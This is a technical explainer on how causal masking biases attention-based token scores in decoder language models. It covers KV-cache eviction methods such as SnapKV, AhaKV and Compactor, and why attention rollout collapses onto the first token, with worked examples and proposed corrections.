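Most of AhaKV's lead over H2O is already present in SnapKV, which beats H2O by 1.3 to 5.1 points. AhaKV scores another 0.4 to 0.7 points higher. This suggests that the window matters more than AhaKV's other changes, although SnapKV also differs from H2O in smoothing scores over neighbouring tokens.

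AhaKV makes two other changes. It sharpens the softmax in long rows, because attention spreads out as the number of keys grows. It also multiplies each score by the squared length of the token's value vector, averaged with its neighbours. Gu and colleagues removed the three components one at a time on five LongBench datasets with LLaMA2-7B. The complete method averaged 50.59. The average fell by 1.26 points without the recent-query window, 0.83 without the sharper softmax and 1.46 without the value-length weighting.

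The position correction was not the largest contributor, and its effect was uneven. Removing the window lowered the score by 2.6 to 2.8 points on two of the datasets but slightly raised it on another. The benefit of using value lengths may also depend on the model. *KVCompose* (2025) found that multiplying attention by value length gave modest gains in some settings with Qwen models but clearly hurt performance with Llama-3.1 8B.

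H2O, which ranks tokens by their total attention, still scored higher than AhaKV on summarisation with three of the four models, including 19.75 against 18.66 with LLaMA3-8B. A summary has to cover the whole document, so total attention may be a better guide there than attention from the last 32 queries. AhaKV did better when the model had to find a particular passage. Qwen2-7B scored 38.33 on this task with AhaKV and 22.67 with H2O, compared with 39.33 with the full cache.

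AhaKV's correction also weakens as the model generates text. The window equalises the number of queries counted for each prompt token, but the published pseudocode adds each new query's weights to a running total, so a token generated early in a long answer accumulates more weights than one generated later.

*ZipCache* tests the choice of queries more cleanly because it changes nothing else. To save time, it can estimate its scores from 10% of the queries. LLaMA3-8B answered 51.10% of GSM8k problems correctly when these were the most recent queries and 47.46% when He and colleagues picked them at random. Using every query gave 52.54%. Nearly every key is visible to all of the recent queries, so dividing each key's score by the number of queries that can attend to it hardly affects the ranking. ZipCache's default is half recent and half random queries, so some of its advantage over column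 sums may come from giving recent queries more influence.

The window can be as short as one query. TOVA, another eviction method, scores tokens by the current query's attention alone. Kim and Park compared it with SnapKV on 16 LongBench tasks and three newer models. When the methods discarded 75% of the cache, SnapKV averaged 40.84 and TOVA 39.58 on Llama-3.1-8B, while on Qwen3-8B they were almost tied (41.90 and 41.91). When they discarded 90%, TOVA scored higher on all three models, by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The methods differ in other ways, but these results give little reason to expect that averaging more rows will always improve a map.

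*A2SF* (2024) reduces the influence of older queries gradually instead of cutting them off. For each new query, it multiplies the existing totals by a forgetting factor α, between 0 and 1, and then adds the new weights. A weight from k queries ago therefore counts α^k times as much as a current one. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary column sum, and setting it to 0 gives the last row.

With a factor of 0.5, token 3 scores 0.65 and token 1 scores 0.58. Above about 0.57, token 1 scores higher again because the first two rows still count too much. In a long text, those rows soon stop mattering. With a factor of 0.99 and uniform attention over 1,000 tokens, the scores of tokens 1 and 500 differ by less than 2%, but the first token still scores more than 100 times as high as the last. A forgetting factor therefore has the same weakness as a window for the newest tokens. A small factor also makes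 the score depend almost entirely on the last few queries. At 0.2, the last query supplies 80% of the total weight.

Every method that relies on past queries assumes that future ones will resemble them. *Expected Attention* (2025) points out that the weights an eviction method needs depend on queries that don't exist yet, and it estimates those weights from the likely distribution of future queries. In Kim and Park's comparison at 75% compression, this estimate beat SnapKV by more than 3 points on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B but lost by 1.3 on Gemma-3-12B. Correcting for the mask reduces the bias against late tokens in a summary of past attention, but it doesn't predict what a later question will ask about.

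### Recomputing attention without the mask

A window of recent queries works well when the user's question is at the end of the prompt. If a document is compressed before anyone asks a question, the last few queries are just the end of the document. *Compactor* (Chari and Van Durme, 2025) argues that there is then no reason to trust this window more than any other. It instead recomputes the softmax without the causal mask and sums its columns. The unmasked weights are used only for scoring, so the model's calculations stay the same.

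Without the mask, every query has the same number of keys, and every key has the same number of queries. The four-token example is ideal for this method because the head scores token 3 higher for every query.

The method assumes that the score between an early query and a later key is meaningful, but the model never uses those scores, and training doesn't directly optimize them. For example, in a head that links pronouns to the nouns they refer to, a pronoun near the start of a text could match a noun several sentences later once the mask is removed. This would raise the noun's score, although the model couldn't have used the noun when processing the pronoun. Chari and Van Durme report stable, interpretable patterns in the unmasked parts of the maps, with high attention to separators and worked examples. These patterns suggest that the scores aren't just noise, but they don't show that the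 scores predict future use.

Computing a full unmasked matrix for a long text takes too much computation, so Compactor divides the text into chunks of 256 tokens and calculates unmasked attention within each one. Almost half the entries in each chunk's matrix come from pairs that the mask would have excluded. Each query distributes a total weight of 1, so the average score in every chunk is 1, whether the chunk contains the key facts of a report or its page headers. A high score means that a token receives more attention than the average token in its chunk, and attention from queries outside the chunk isn't counted.

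Chari and Van Durme's method, Compactor, combines these scores with leverage scores, which measure how distinctive a token's key vector is and don't depend on attention. Compactor did much better than SnapKV when neither method knew the question in advance. With 25% of the cache, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.425 on LongBench with Compactor and 0.344 with SnapKV, compared with 0.455 with the full cache. Chari and Van Durme applied smoothing and value-length scaling to every method they tested, so neither explains the difference.

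The leverage scores might, however. In an ablation on RULER, a set of 13 synthetic long-text tasks, Llama 3.1 scored as follows with and without the unmasked attention:

| Share of cache kept | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 93.8 | 87.4 | 77.5 | 59.5 |
| Leverage scores alone | 93.1 | 81.7 | 60.2 | 34.7 |

The unmasked scores clearly add useful information at high compression. But this ablation compares them only with using no attention scores, so it doesn't measure the benefit of removing the mask. Measuring that would require a third version with masked attention in the same chunks.

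### Removing the average profile by position

We can also compare each token's score with what is normal for its position, instead of correcting the counts. One possible reference is the uniform baseline. Subtracting it from the four-token column sums gives −0.13, −0.13, +0.32 and −0.05, and dividing by it gives 0.94, 0.88, 1.54 and 0.80. Both put token 3 first. The uniform baseline has the same problem with local heads as the count corrections, because it assigns early tokens much more attention than those heads give them.

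We could instead average the model's own maps over many texts of similar length and divide by the resulting profile. For the ten-token local head, this profile is flat through most of the text, so dividing by it doesn't distort the map there. The profile also captures a sink on the first token, which the uniform baseline misses.

The correction also removes anything common to all the texts, whether or not the mask caused it. If the head gave token 3 twice the weight in every four-token text, the measured profile would be identical to the map, and the corrected map would give every token a score of 1. That is fine if we want to know what distinguishes one text from another. But if every prompt begins with instructions that the model relies on, the correction will remove much of the evidence that it relies on them.

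Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, use a version of this approach to compare models. They average the attention each token receives over all query positions, multiply it by the length of the vector the head adds to the output for that token, and sum the results over every head in the model. They don't divide by the number of queries that can see each token or adjust for row length, so the raw scores still contain the slope from the mask.

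Because tokenizers split text differently, one study first assigns each token's score to the characters it covers. To remove early-token bias, it then divides each document into 50 bins by relative position and subtracts the average for each bin before calculating rank correlations. The study used 850 documents and 67 models from 38 families, with 0.27 billion to 117 billion parameters.

After this adjustment, each model's scores had an average correlation of 0.87 with the other models' consensus on the same document, but only 0.02 with their consensus on a different document. The mask affects all documents in the same way, so if the agreement came from a shared slope that the bins had failed to remove, the scores would also correlate across documents. The models therefore agree about something in the text itself.

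Agreement between models doesn't show that the scores measure influence correctly, since all the models could share the same error. Maiorca and colleagues also compared the scores with the input-output Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input embedding. For each token, they summed the sizes of these derivatives over all later positions to estimate how much a small change to the token's embedding would affect the model's predictions in the rest of the text.

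This comparison used 85 documents and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The correlation, again after removing the bin averages, was 0.635 with value lengths included and 0.534 without them. Comparing the attention scores of one document with the Jacobian of another gave a correlation of 0.022. These results support using value-weighted attention as a rough guide to which tokens have more influence than others at similar positions, at least in this model. The difference between 0.635 and 0.534 also gives a separate estimate of what value weighting contributes, because both figures use the same position correction.

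The two measures should be somewhat related. In a single attention layer with the attention weights held fixed, the derivative of the output with respect to a token is the token's attention weight multiplied by the head's value and output matrices. The Jacobian of a whole model also includes the effects of changes in the attention weights and of later layers, which the attention score leaves out.

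The Jacobian measure sums over later positions, so it also favours tokens visible to more queries. Subtracting the bin averages removes this effect from both the map and the Jacobian measure, along with any real difference in influence between the beginning and end of a document. We therefore can't use the correlation of 0.635 to determine how much of the early-token weight in the original map was justified.

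## Why attention rollout drifts towards the first token

Attention rollout favours early tokens because it multiplies masked matrices, and the causal mask only lets weight move towards the start of the text. This happens even in the last row, which is the row that matters for the next prediction, although the unequal counts that distort a query-averaged map don't directly affect that row.

### A sum over backward paths

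For a model with L layers, rollout replaces each layer's attention matrix A with

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

and multiplies the results, with the top layer on the left:

P = R(L) × R(L − 1) × ... × R(1)

The entry P(i, j) is the share of the final vector at position i that rollout attributes to input token j. Every row of P sums to 1.

The usual mixing weight of 1/2 comes from Abnar and Zuidema's simplified layer, which adds attention-weighted averages of the old vectors to the old vectors themselves. The matrix for that layer is I + A. Its rows sum to 2, so dividing by 2 gives the residual path and attention a weight of 1/2 each. These weights don't depend on how large the two parts are in a real model.

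*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains the matrix product as a sum over paths. A path runs from an output position down through the layers to an input token. We multiply the weights along each path, then add the products for all paths that end at the same token.

The weights can also be read as probabilities in a random walk that starts at the last position, above the top layer, and goes down one layer at a time. In each layer, the walk stays at its current position with probability 1 − λ, which is the residual path. Otherwise, it moves to a visible key drawn according to the current position's attention weights. P(n, j) is the probability that the walk ends at token j.

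Under a causal mask, a path can only stay where it is or move to an earlier position. A path that reaches position 1 stays there through all the remaining layers, because token 1 is the only key visible from that position. More paths also end at early tokens. Over three layers, 20 paths start from position 4, of which 10 end at token 1, 6 at token 2, 3 at token 3 and 1 at token 4.

Suppose every layer has the attention matrix from the four-token example, in which token 3 gets twice the weight of any other visible token. With λ = 1/2, the last row of the rollout is:

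| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 layer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 layers | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 3 layers | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 6 layers | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 12 layers | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 12 layers, same scores without the mask | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Token 4 starts with a high weight because of the residual path. Among the other tokens, token 3 has the highest weight for the first two layers. Token 1 overtakes it in the third layer and token 2 narrowly overtakes it in the sixth, although no query that can attend to token 3 gives either of them more weight than token 3. Without the mask, token 3 keeps twice the weight of every other token at any depth, excluding token 4's residual share.

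In both cases, the rows of the product become more alike as depth grows, so the map depends less on the query. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analyse this for models without a causal mask. They measure how alike the rows are with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows. When it is close to zero, all the rows are nearly identical. Their shared pattern depends on the attention weights and need not be uniform. In models they trained to predict people's ages from metabolic measurements, the rows grew more alike with depth.

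Under a causal mask, the first row of every attention matrix is (1, 0, 0, ...), so the first row of their product is too. If all the rows of the product become alike, they must therefore match that first row, which puts all its weight on the first token.

### Uniform attention, worked exactly

If every query spreads its attention equally, a jump from position i lands on average at position (i + 1)/2, which halves the distance from position 1. A path makes such a jump with probability λ in each layer, so its expected distance from position 1 shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ/2 per layer. After L layers, a path that started at position n has an expected distance of

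(n − 1)(1 − λ/2)^L

For four tokens and λ = 1/2, uniform attention gives:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Expected distance from position 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 layers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 1.69 |
| 3 layers | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| 12 layers | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Every path that ends at a later token ends at least one position away from token 1, so the later tokens' combined weight can't exceed the expected distance from token 1. With 256 tokens, 36 layers and λ = 1/2, that distance is 255 × 0.75^36, or about 0.008. The first token therefore holds at least 99% of the weight, even though every query attends equally to all its visible keys.

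A map like this can't describe a working language model. Many models start every text with the same special token, and if 99% of the final vector came from that token, the prediction would hardly depend on the prompt.

Longer texts delay the collapse only a little. Under uniform attention, a path from position n takes an average of 1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(n − 1)) attention steps to reach token 1, or roughly ln n + 1.6. This comes to 7.1 steps for 256 tokens, 8.5 for 1,000 and 13.1 for 100,000. With λ = 1/2, half the layers on a typical path are attention steps, so these paths take about 14, 17 and 26 layers. The ten decoders that Herasimchyk and colleagues studied have between 28 and 80 layers.

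Lowering the mixing weight has a much larger effect. This table shows how much of the original distance from position 1 remains on average under uniform attention:

| | 6 layers | 12 layers | 36 layers | 80 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 1 (no residual path) | 1.6% | 0.02% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| λ = 0.5 | 18% | 3.2% | 0.003% | under 0.001% |
| λ = 0.1 | 74% | 54% | 16% | 1.7% |
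| λ = 0.02 | 94% | 89% | 70% | 45% |

These percentages do not depend on the text's length. With λ = 1/2, a six-layer decoder, as deep as the encoder on which Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout, would keep 18% of the distance. A 36-layer decoder would keep almost none of it.

### The weight of every token

Chowdhury derives the exact weight of each token under uniform attention. The formula is a sum over the number of attention steps in a path, and collecting its terms with the binomial theorem gives a shorter version:

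P(n, j) = C(n − 1, j − 1) × the sum over m from j to n of (−1)^(m − j) × C(n − j, m − j) × (1 − λ + λ/m)^L

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the first of four tokens and λ = 1/2, this comes to

1 − 3(3/4)^L + 3(2/3)^L − (5/8)^L

which gives 0.26 after two layers, 0.38 after three and 0.92 after twelve.

The formula is hard to compute accurately for long texts. With 256 tokens, it adds and subtracts terms with binomial coefficients as large as 10^75, and the rounding errors in ordinary floating-point arithmetic swamp the answer. It is easier to start with a row vector that has a 1 at the last position and 0 elsewhere, then multiply it by R once for each layer.

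Chowdhury also gives a version for very long texts that is easier to interpret. Let x = j/n be a token's relative position. After H attention steps, and without the residual path, the density of weight at x is

(ln(1/x))^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

Each attention step multiplies the current position by a random fraction between 0 and 1, so a path's position after H steps is the product of H such fractions. The density at position x is flat after one step and ln(1/x) after two. After 12 steps, the density at the middle of the text is about 4 × 10^−10, compared with 1 for an even spread.

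With the residual connection, paths make different numbers of attention steps. A share of (1 − λ)^L make none, so they end at the last token. Chowdhury describes the resulting profile as a U-shape, with high weight at the start, a spike at the end and little in between.

The size of that spike depends heavily on the mixing weight. In a 24-layer model with λ = 1/2, the paths that never leave the last position hold 0.00000006 of the weight. They hold at least 10% only if λ is about 0.09 or less. On the logarithmic scale that Chowdhury uses, even a tiny spike stands out from its neighbours, so a plot can be U-shaped even when the rollout gives the last token almost nothing.

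Chowdhury tested the theory on an untrained 24-layer version of Qwen2, a language model with half a billion parameters, using texts of 2,048 tokens. Chowdhury measured each input token's influence by taking the derivative of the final vector with respect to that token. The predicted and measured profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99, and removing the rotary position encoding barely changed the ranking of positions. Early tokens therefore have a real advantage in an untrained model.

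Chowdhury then measured a trained version of the same architecture on 200 texts. Influence remained high at both ends, but the high-influence region at the end now covered the last 10–15% of tokens, and sharp peaks appeared at boundaries between documents. These results support the direction of the drift, but not a rollout that puts nearly all the weight on token 1.

### When attention is not uniform

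*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that rollout without a residual path collapses under learned attention too. The theorem assumes that the query and key matrices have bounded size in every layer, and that the product of the value matrices stays bounded as depth grows. These conditions keep attention scores within a fixed range, so after the softmax, every query in every layer gives each visible key at least some fixed weight ε > 0.

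The rest of the argument follows from the mask. Take any token j after the first. From position j or any later position, at least j − 1 earlier keys are visible, and each gets a weight of at least ε. At least a fraction (j − 1)ε of the weight at or beyond position j therefore moves to positions before j in every layer, and the mask stops it from coming back. The weight that remains on token j after t layers is at most a constant times

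(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

As more layers are combined, the rollout weight on every token except the first shrinks exponentially to zero. This happens regardless of the text's meaning, because even a query that attends strongly to a late token gives a little weight to earlier tokens at each layer.

For models of realistic depth, though, the theorem guarantees very little. The minimum weight ε can't exceed 1/n, because a query's weights over n visible keys sum to 1. With 1,000 tokens, the factor for token 2 is therefore at least 0.999 per layer, or 0.965 over 36 layers. If the scores in a row can differ by 5, the guaranteed minimum is only about 0.000007, and the factor over 36 layers is 0.9998. But uniform attention without a residual path would actually leave less than a ten-millionth of the weight outside token 1 at that depth. The theorem only gives the limit for an infinitely deep rollout, so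 we need the model's own matrices to see how far a 36-layer rollout has gone.

The paper also covers models in which each query can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Their rollout still converges on the first token, because a path can reach it in several steps, but the guaranteed rate is much slower.

In practice, such a window can prevent the collapse. Suppose every head spreads its attention equally over the ten most recent tokens, including the current one. A path can then move back at most nine positions per layer, or 324 positions over 36 layers. In a text of 1,000 tokens, tokens 1 to 675 therefore get zero weight in the last row. With λ = 1/2, the average path moves back only 81 positions, to position 919, so convergence on the first token would take hundreds of layers.

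A few heads that attend much further back are enough to restore much of the drift. If one head in ten attends uniformly to all visible tokens and rollout averages the heads, then with λ = 1/2, 84% of paths through 36 layers include at least one jump through that head.

The mask determines where the rollout drifts. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) treats the mask as a network of links between tokens. It calls a token a centre node if every position can attend to it, directly or through other tokens. Every token is a centre node when there is no mask, but only the first token is under a causal mask.

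*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* tests the same idea on a prefix mask, which lets every token attend to all of the first K tokens. The weight in a deep rollout then converges on those K tokens, and each keeps some of it. The paper connects this with an earlier finding that models with prefix masks have attention sinks on all the prefix tokens. That connection is suggestive, but a rollout can collapse without sinks, as it does under uniform attention.

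The same paper's experiments with small attention-only networks provide some direct evidence that depth can affect behaviour in this way. Each network had to find the label of an item among eight labelled items. The researchers trained the networks on data in which the answer was equally likely to be at any position, then tested them on sequences with two identical items at different positions, only one of which had the correct label. Deeper networks favoured earlier positions more strongly, whichever position encoding they used. These networks lack most of the components of a real language model, so we can't infer from the results how strong the effect is in one.

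### What moves weight towards later tokens

Herasimchyk and colleagues extend the analysis to models with a residual path and position encodings. For a finite number of layers, they prove that:

- Adding a layer never reduces the total weight on the first k tokens, for any k.
- Lowering the mixing weight in any layer moves weight towards later tokens or leaves it unchanged.
- Adding a position encoding that favours recent keys has the same effect.

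These results assume that, for any k, a later query puts no more total weight on the first k tokens than an earlier query does. The four-token example satisfies this assumption, but a real model's attention on a single text may not.

The assumption is needed because adding a layer at the top changes where paths start. Without the residual path, if query 4 attends only to token 1 in the first layer, a one-layer rollout for position 4 gives all the weight to token 1. If query 4 attends only to position 3 in the second layer, and query 3 attends only to itself in the first, the two-layer rollout for position 4 gives all the weight to token 3.

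Within one fixed rollout, we need no assumption, because each step down from the top layer can only leave the weight where it is or move it to an earlier token. The assumption matters when we compare maps for successive layers of the same model, where early-token weight on one text can fall as well as rise.

Attention weights averaged over many texts nearly satisfy this rule. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the total weight on the first k tokens for every pair of queries. In models with rotary encoding, about 0.42% of the comparisons broke the rule, by an average of only 0.00008. Their proofs therefore describe a model's average positional profile better than its profile on a single prompt.

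The effect of position encoding is easiest to see in ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between query and key. If the penalty is m per token, the weight in a single layer falls off roughly as e^(−mx) at a distance of x tokens. But the number of paths to a token grows with its distance and with the number of layers. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* combines the two effects for rollout without a residual path. Up to constant factors, the weight peaks at a distance of

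(L − 1)/(e^m − 1)

With 36 layers and a penalty of 0.1 per token, the peak is about 330 tokens back. With a penalty of 0.01, it would be about 3,500 tokens back, so in a 2,000-token text this estimate rises all the way to the first token. A recency preference that is obvious in every layer can therefore disappear from the rollout. The paper finds a similar trade-off for rotary encoding, whose decay with distance is much weaker.

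The residual path may prevent collapse altogether. Herasimchyk and colleagues let the mixing weight differ between layers and prove that, at infinite depth, the rollout collapses onto the first token if the sum of all the mixing weights is infinite, while every token keeps some weight in its own row if the sum is finite. The proof again assumes bounded query and key matrices, limited growth from the value matrices, and any position penalties within a fixed range.

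The sum of the mixing weights matters because it is the average number of attention steps in a path. If the mixing weight is 1/t² in layer t, starting with the second layer, the sum is finite, and at least half of all paths never take an attention step, however many layers we add. If the weight is instead 1/t, the sum grows without limit. The share of paths that have never taken an attention step is then 1/T after T layers, which approaches zero as T grows.

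A fixed mixing weight of 1/2 adds 1/2 to the sum at every layer, so the sum grows without limit as layers are added, and the rollout collapses. Any fixed mixing weight above zero has the same effect, although a smaller one, such as 0.01, takes more layers. Adding the identity matrix to each layer, as standard rollout does, delays the collapse but can't prevent it.

A real model has a finite number of layers, so its mixing weights have a finite sum. In practice, the drift depends on how that sum compares with the number of attention steps a path needs to reach the first token. For 256 tokens and uniform attention, the average path needs 7.1 steps. With 36 layers and λ = 1/2, the sum is 18, so most paths reach the first token with many layers to spare. With λ = 0.1, the sum is 3.6, and the average path ends about 40 positions after the first token. The mixing weight alone can therefore determine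 whether the map shows anything beyond token 1.

### LayerNorm and recency

Rollout also leaves out layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales the vector at each position to a standard length. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this step can make attention favour recent tokens even when the model has no position encoding.

In a simplified model with no learned parameters, each position's normalised vector serves as its own query, key and value. After the first layer, the vector at position i is a mixture of tokens 1 to i. This mixture shares more tokens with the mixture at a nearby earlier position than with one near the start, so the nearby key gets a higher attention score.

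Without LayerNorm, averaging over more tokens also shortens the later key's vector, which cancels this advantage and gives every key before the query the same score. LayerNorm removes the difference in length, so the second layer's scores rise steadily towards more recent keys.

With random, unrelated token vectors, the effect is tiny. In Kim and colleagues' formula for vectors of dimension 64, query 10's score for key 9 is only about 0.3% higher than its score for key 1. Their simulation of ten such tokens, averaged over 100,000 runs, showed no clear recency bias. A clear bias appeared when they added the same random vector to every token, which imitates the high similarity between token vectors in trained models. Including the residual path weakened this bias. They didn't test learned parameters, multiple heads or rotary encoding, so the size of the effect in a real decoder is unknown.

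The calculations for uniform attention leave out this effect because they use equal scores in every layer. A rollout computed from a real model includes any bias towards recent tokens that LayerNorm has produced in the attention weights, but not the rescaling itself, which changes how much of each token's content passes to the next layer.

LayerNorm can also preserve differences between positions even when rollout implies that those differences are lost. Wu and colleagues prove that without LayerNorm, and with bounded parameters, repeated attention makes the vectors at all positions converge to a common vector. With LayerNorm, some value matrices still lead to this outcome, but the researchers construct others for which the vectors remain distinct at any depth. Rollout doesn't use the value matrices, so under a causal mask it would put all the weight on the first token in both cases.

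## Correcting attention rollout

We corrected query-averaged maps for visible keys and visible queries. Applying the same corrections to every layer before multiplying doesn't stop rollout's drift towards the first token. One correction has no effect, and the other only delays the drift.

### Two normalisations that fail

Multiplying each row by its number of visible keys doesn't change the rollout. Rollout needs rows that sum to 1, because otherwise its result isn't a set of shares. We therefore have to divide every row in every layer by the same number we multiplied it by. In the four-token example, the last row (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (0.8, 0.8, 1.6, 0.8), which sums to 4, and dividing by 4 restores the original row.

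Leaving out the division doesn't help either. Uniform attention would then fill the visible part of every matrix with ones, and after three layers the four tokens would score 10, 6, 3 and 1, which is the number of paths to each.

Dividing each column by its number of visible queries does change the matrix. The last row becomes (0.05, 0.07, 0.20, 0.20), and after we rescale it to sum to 1, it is (0.10, 0.13, 0.39, 0.39). If we do this in every layer and use a mixing weight of 1/2, the last row of the rollout compares with the standard one as follows:

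| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 layers, standard | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 3 layers, columns divided | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 12 layers, standard | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 12 layers, columns divided | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 24 layers, standard | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 24 layers, columns divided | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

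Token 1 now overtakes token 3 in the fifth layer instead of the third, but it still ends up with almost all the weight. The matrix is still lower-triangular with a first row of (1, 0, 0, 0), so token 1 keeps absorbing weight.

The division also distorts rows that were already correct. In the last row, the head gives token 3 twice the weight of token 4, but the division makes their weights equal. With uniform attention over 1,000 tokens, the last row after division would give the last token 1,000 times the weight of the first.

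### Rescaling columns without renormalising

Lin, Wang and Tang (2024), in *Training-Free Open-Ended Object Detection and Segmentation via Attention as Prompts*, encountered this drift in a practical system, VL-SAM. It uses a vision-language model, a decoder that reads patches of an image as tokens, to name the objects in the image. A rollout map for each name shows where the object is. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) then traces the object's outline, starting from the peak of the map.

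Under a causal mask, the rollout collapsed and no longer located the objects. To correct this, Lin and colleagues multiply each column by 1 − (L₀ − 1)/L, where L₀ is the number of queries that can attend to that key. If L is the total number of tokens n, the factor for column j is j/n, so the first column shrinks the most.

Rescaling the rows to sum to 1 would have made this another failed normalisation, but their description has no such step. Without it, position 1 also loses weight in every layer. The result still isn't neutral. With uniform attention and no residual path, the four tokens would hold shares of 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20 after two layers, and 0.65, 0.28, 0.06 and 0.01 after twelve.

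Even this rough correction made a large difference. Lin and colleagues tested it on CODA, a collection of driving scenes with unusual objects, and measured average recall, which is roughly the percentage of objects the system finds:

| Map | Average recall |
| --- | --- |
| Last layer's attention, averaged over heads | 2.2 |
| Rollout | 0.1 |
| Rollout with rescaled columns | 8.5 |
| The same, with weighted heads | 10.1 |

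Multiplying the layers' attention maps preserves useful information about location only if something limits the drift toward early tokens. The test can't show how much of the damage the mask caused, because shrinking the early columns would also suppress a learned attention sink on one of the first patches.

The head weights may also slow the drift. Lin and colleagues weight each head by its largest attention weight, averaged over queries, so the rows of the weighted attention matrix sum to less than 1. They then add the unscaled identity matrix. If the rows summed to 0.3 before this addition, the effective mixing weight would be 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23, instead of 1/2. *VL-SAM-V2* (2025) still uses VL-SAM's maps to propose objects.

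### Dividing by a baseline rollout

We can also leave the layers alone and compare the finished rollout with what the mask would produce by itself. To do this, we compute a second rollout with uniform attention and the same number of tokens, the same depth and the same mixing weight. Then we divide the first rollout by the second. For two layers without a residual path, the four-token example gives:

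| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollout | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Ratio | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.92 | 0.64 |

Token 1 has the most weight in the rollout, but less than the mask alone would give it. Token 3 has almost twice the weight that the mask alone would give it, so it ranks first after the correction.

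The rollout and the baseline have to use the same mixing weight λ. With λ = 1/2, the two-layer rollout is (0.21, 0.16, 0.27, 0.36), and dividing it by the matching baseline gives 0.82, 0.83, 1.67 and 0.92. Dividing it by the baseline in the table, which has no residual path, would give 0.40, 0.59, 1.85 and 5.76. Token 4 would then rank first, but only because the residual path keeps weight on the last token.

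The ratios don't measure preference exactly. The head scores tokens 1, 2 and 4 equally, yet token 4 gets the lowest ratio. In both layers, token 3 takes weight from token 4, which receives 0.20 instead of the 0.25 it would get under uniform attention. Tokens 1 and 2 also receive weight from rows where token 3 isn't visible. No published study seems to have tested this division against measured influence in a decoder, so for now the argument for it rests on calculations like these.

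### What goes wrong in deep models

With 12 layers and no residual path, the baseline weight of token 4 is (1/4)^12, or about 6 in 100 million. This is the smallest positive number that float16 can hold. With one more layer, the weight would round to zero and the ratio would be undefined.

In longer texts, even 32-bit arithmetic can round baselines to zero. With 256 tokens, this happens to the last token's baseline after 19 attention-only layers. Double precision can still represent it after 36 layers, so we should convert the attention matrices to double precision before multiplying them. But conversion can't undo earlier rounding. Many models run in bfloat16, which rounds each weight by up to 0.4%. Over 36 layers, these errors could change a ratio by at most about 15%.

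The larger problem is that division magnifies whatever is left after a collapse. These are the ratios for the four-token example at different depths and mixing weights:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Rollout weight outside token 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 layers, λ = 1 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.92 | 0.64 | 56% |
| 12 layers, λ = 1 | 1.00 | 2.56 | 59.6 | 0.07 | 0.2% |
| 12 layers, λ = 1/2 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 3.16 | 0.61 | 11% |
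| 12 layers, λ = 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.72 | 0.94 | 75% |

In the second row, token 3 has a ratio of nearly 60 but holds only 0.03% of the rollout. The head gives token 3 half of query 3's attention in every layer, compared with a third under uniform attention, so each additional layer multiplies the ratio by about 1.5. Since the head's preference is the same at every depth, the ratio mostly reflects the number of layers.

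Subtracting the baseline avoids these huge ratios, but it can't recover a collapsed map. For 12 attention-only layers, token 2 has the largest difference (+0.0011), compared with +0.0003 for token 3. With λ = 1/2, token 3 again has the largest difference (+0.027).

It therefore makes sense to check how much weight the rollout leaves outside token 1 before correcting anything. If it leaves less than 1%, the mixing weight is probably too high, and lowering it will help more than any division by a baseline. Even if the rollout as a whole hasn't collapsed onto token 1, a few tokens can have very small baselines, and leaving those out is safer than ranking them by their ratios.

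### Choosing the baseline

Uniform attention is the easiest baseline to compute, and it reflects only the effect of the mask. As with query-averaged maps, it fits local heads badly, and in a rollout the mismatch compounds across layers. With λ = 1/2 and 36 layers of the ten-token local heads from earlier, the average path through a 1,000-token text ends at position 919. The token there has about 2% of the weight in the rollout, but about 2 parts in a trillion in the uniform baseline. The ratio of rollout to baseline would therefore be around ten billion for this token, although the heads have no preference among the tokens they attend to.

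If the model uses ALiBi's distance penalties, a baseline computed from the positional encoding alone accounts for heads that attend locally. Herasimchyk and colleagues build this baseline by setting the content-dependent part of each attention score to zero, keeping the penalties, applying the mask and softmax, and averaging over heads. A head with a steep penalty then attends locally in the baseline too.

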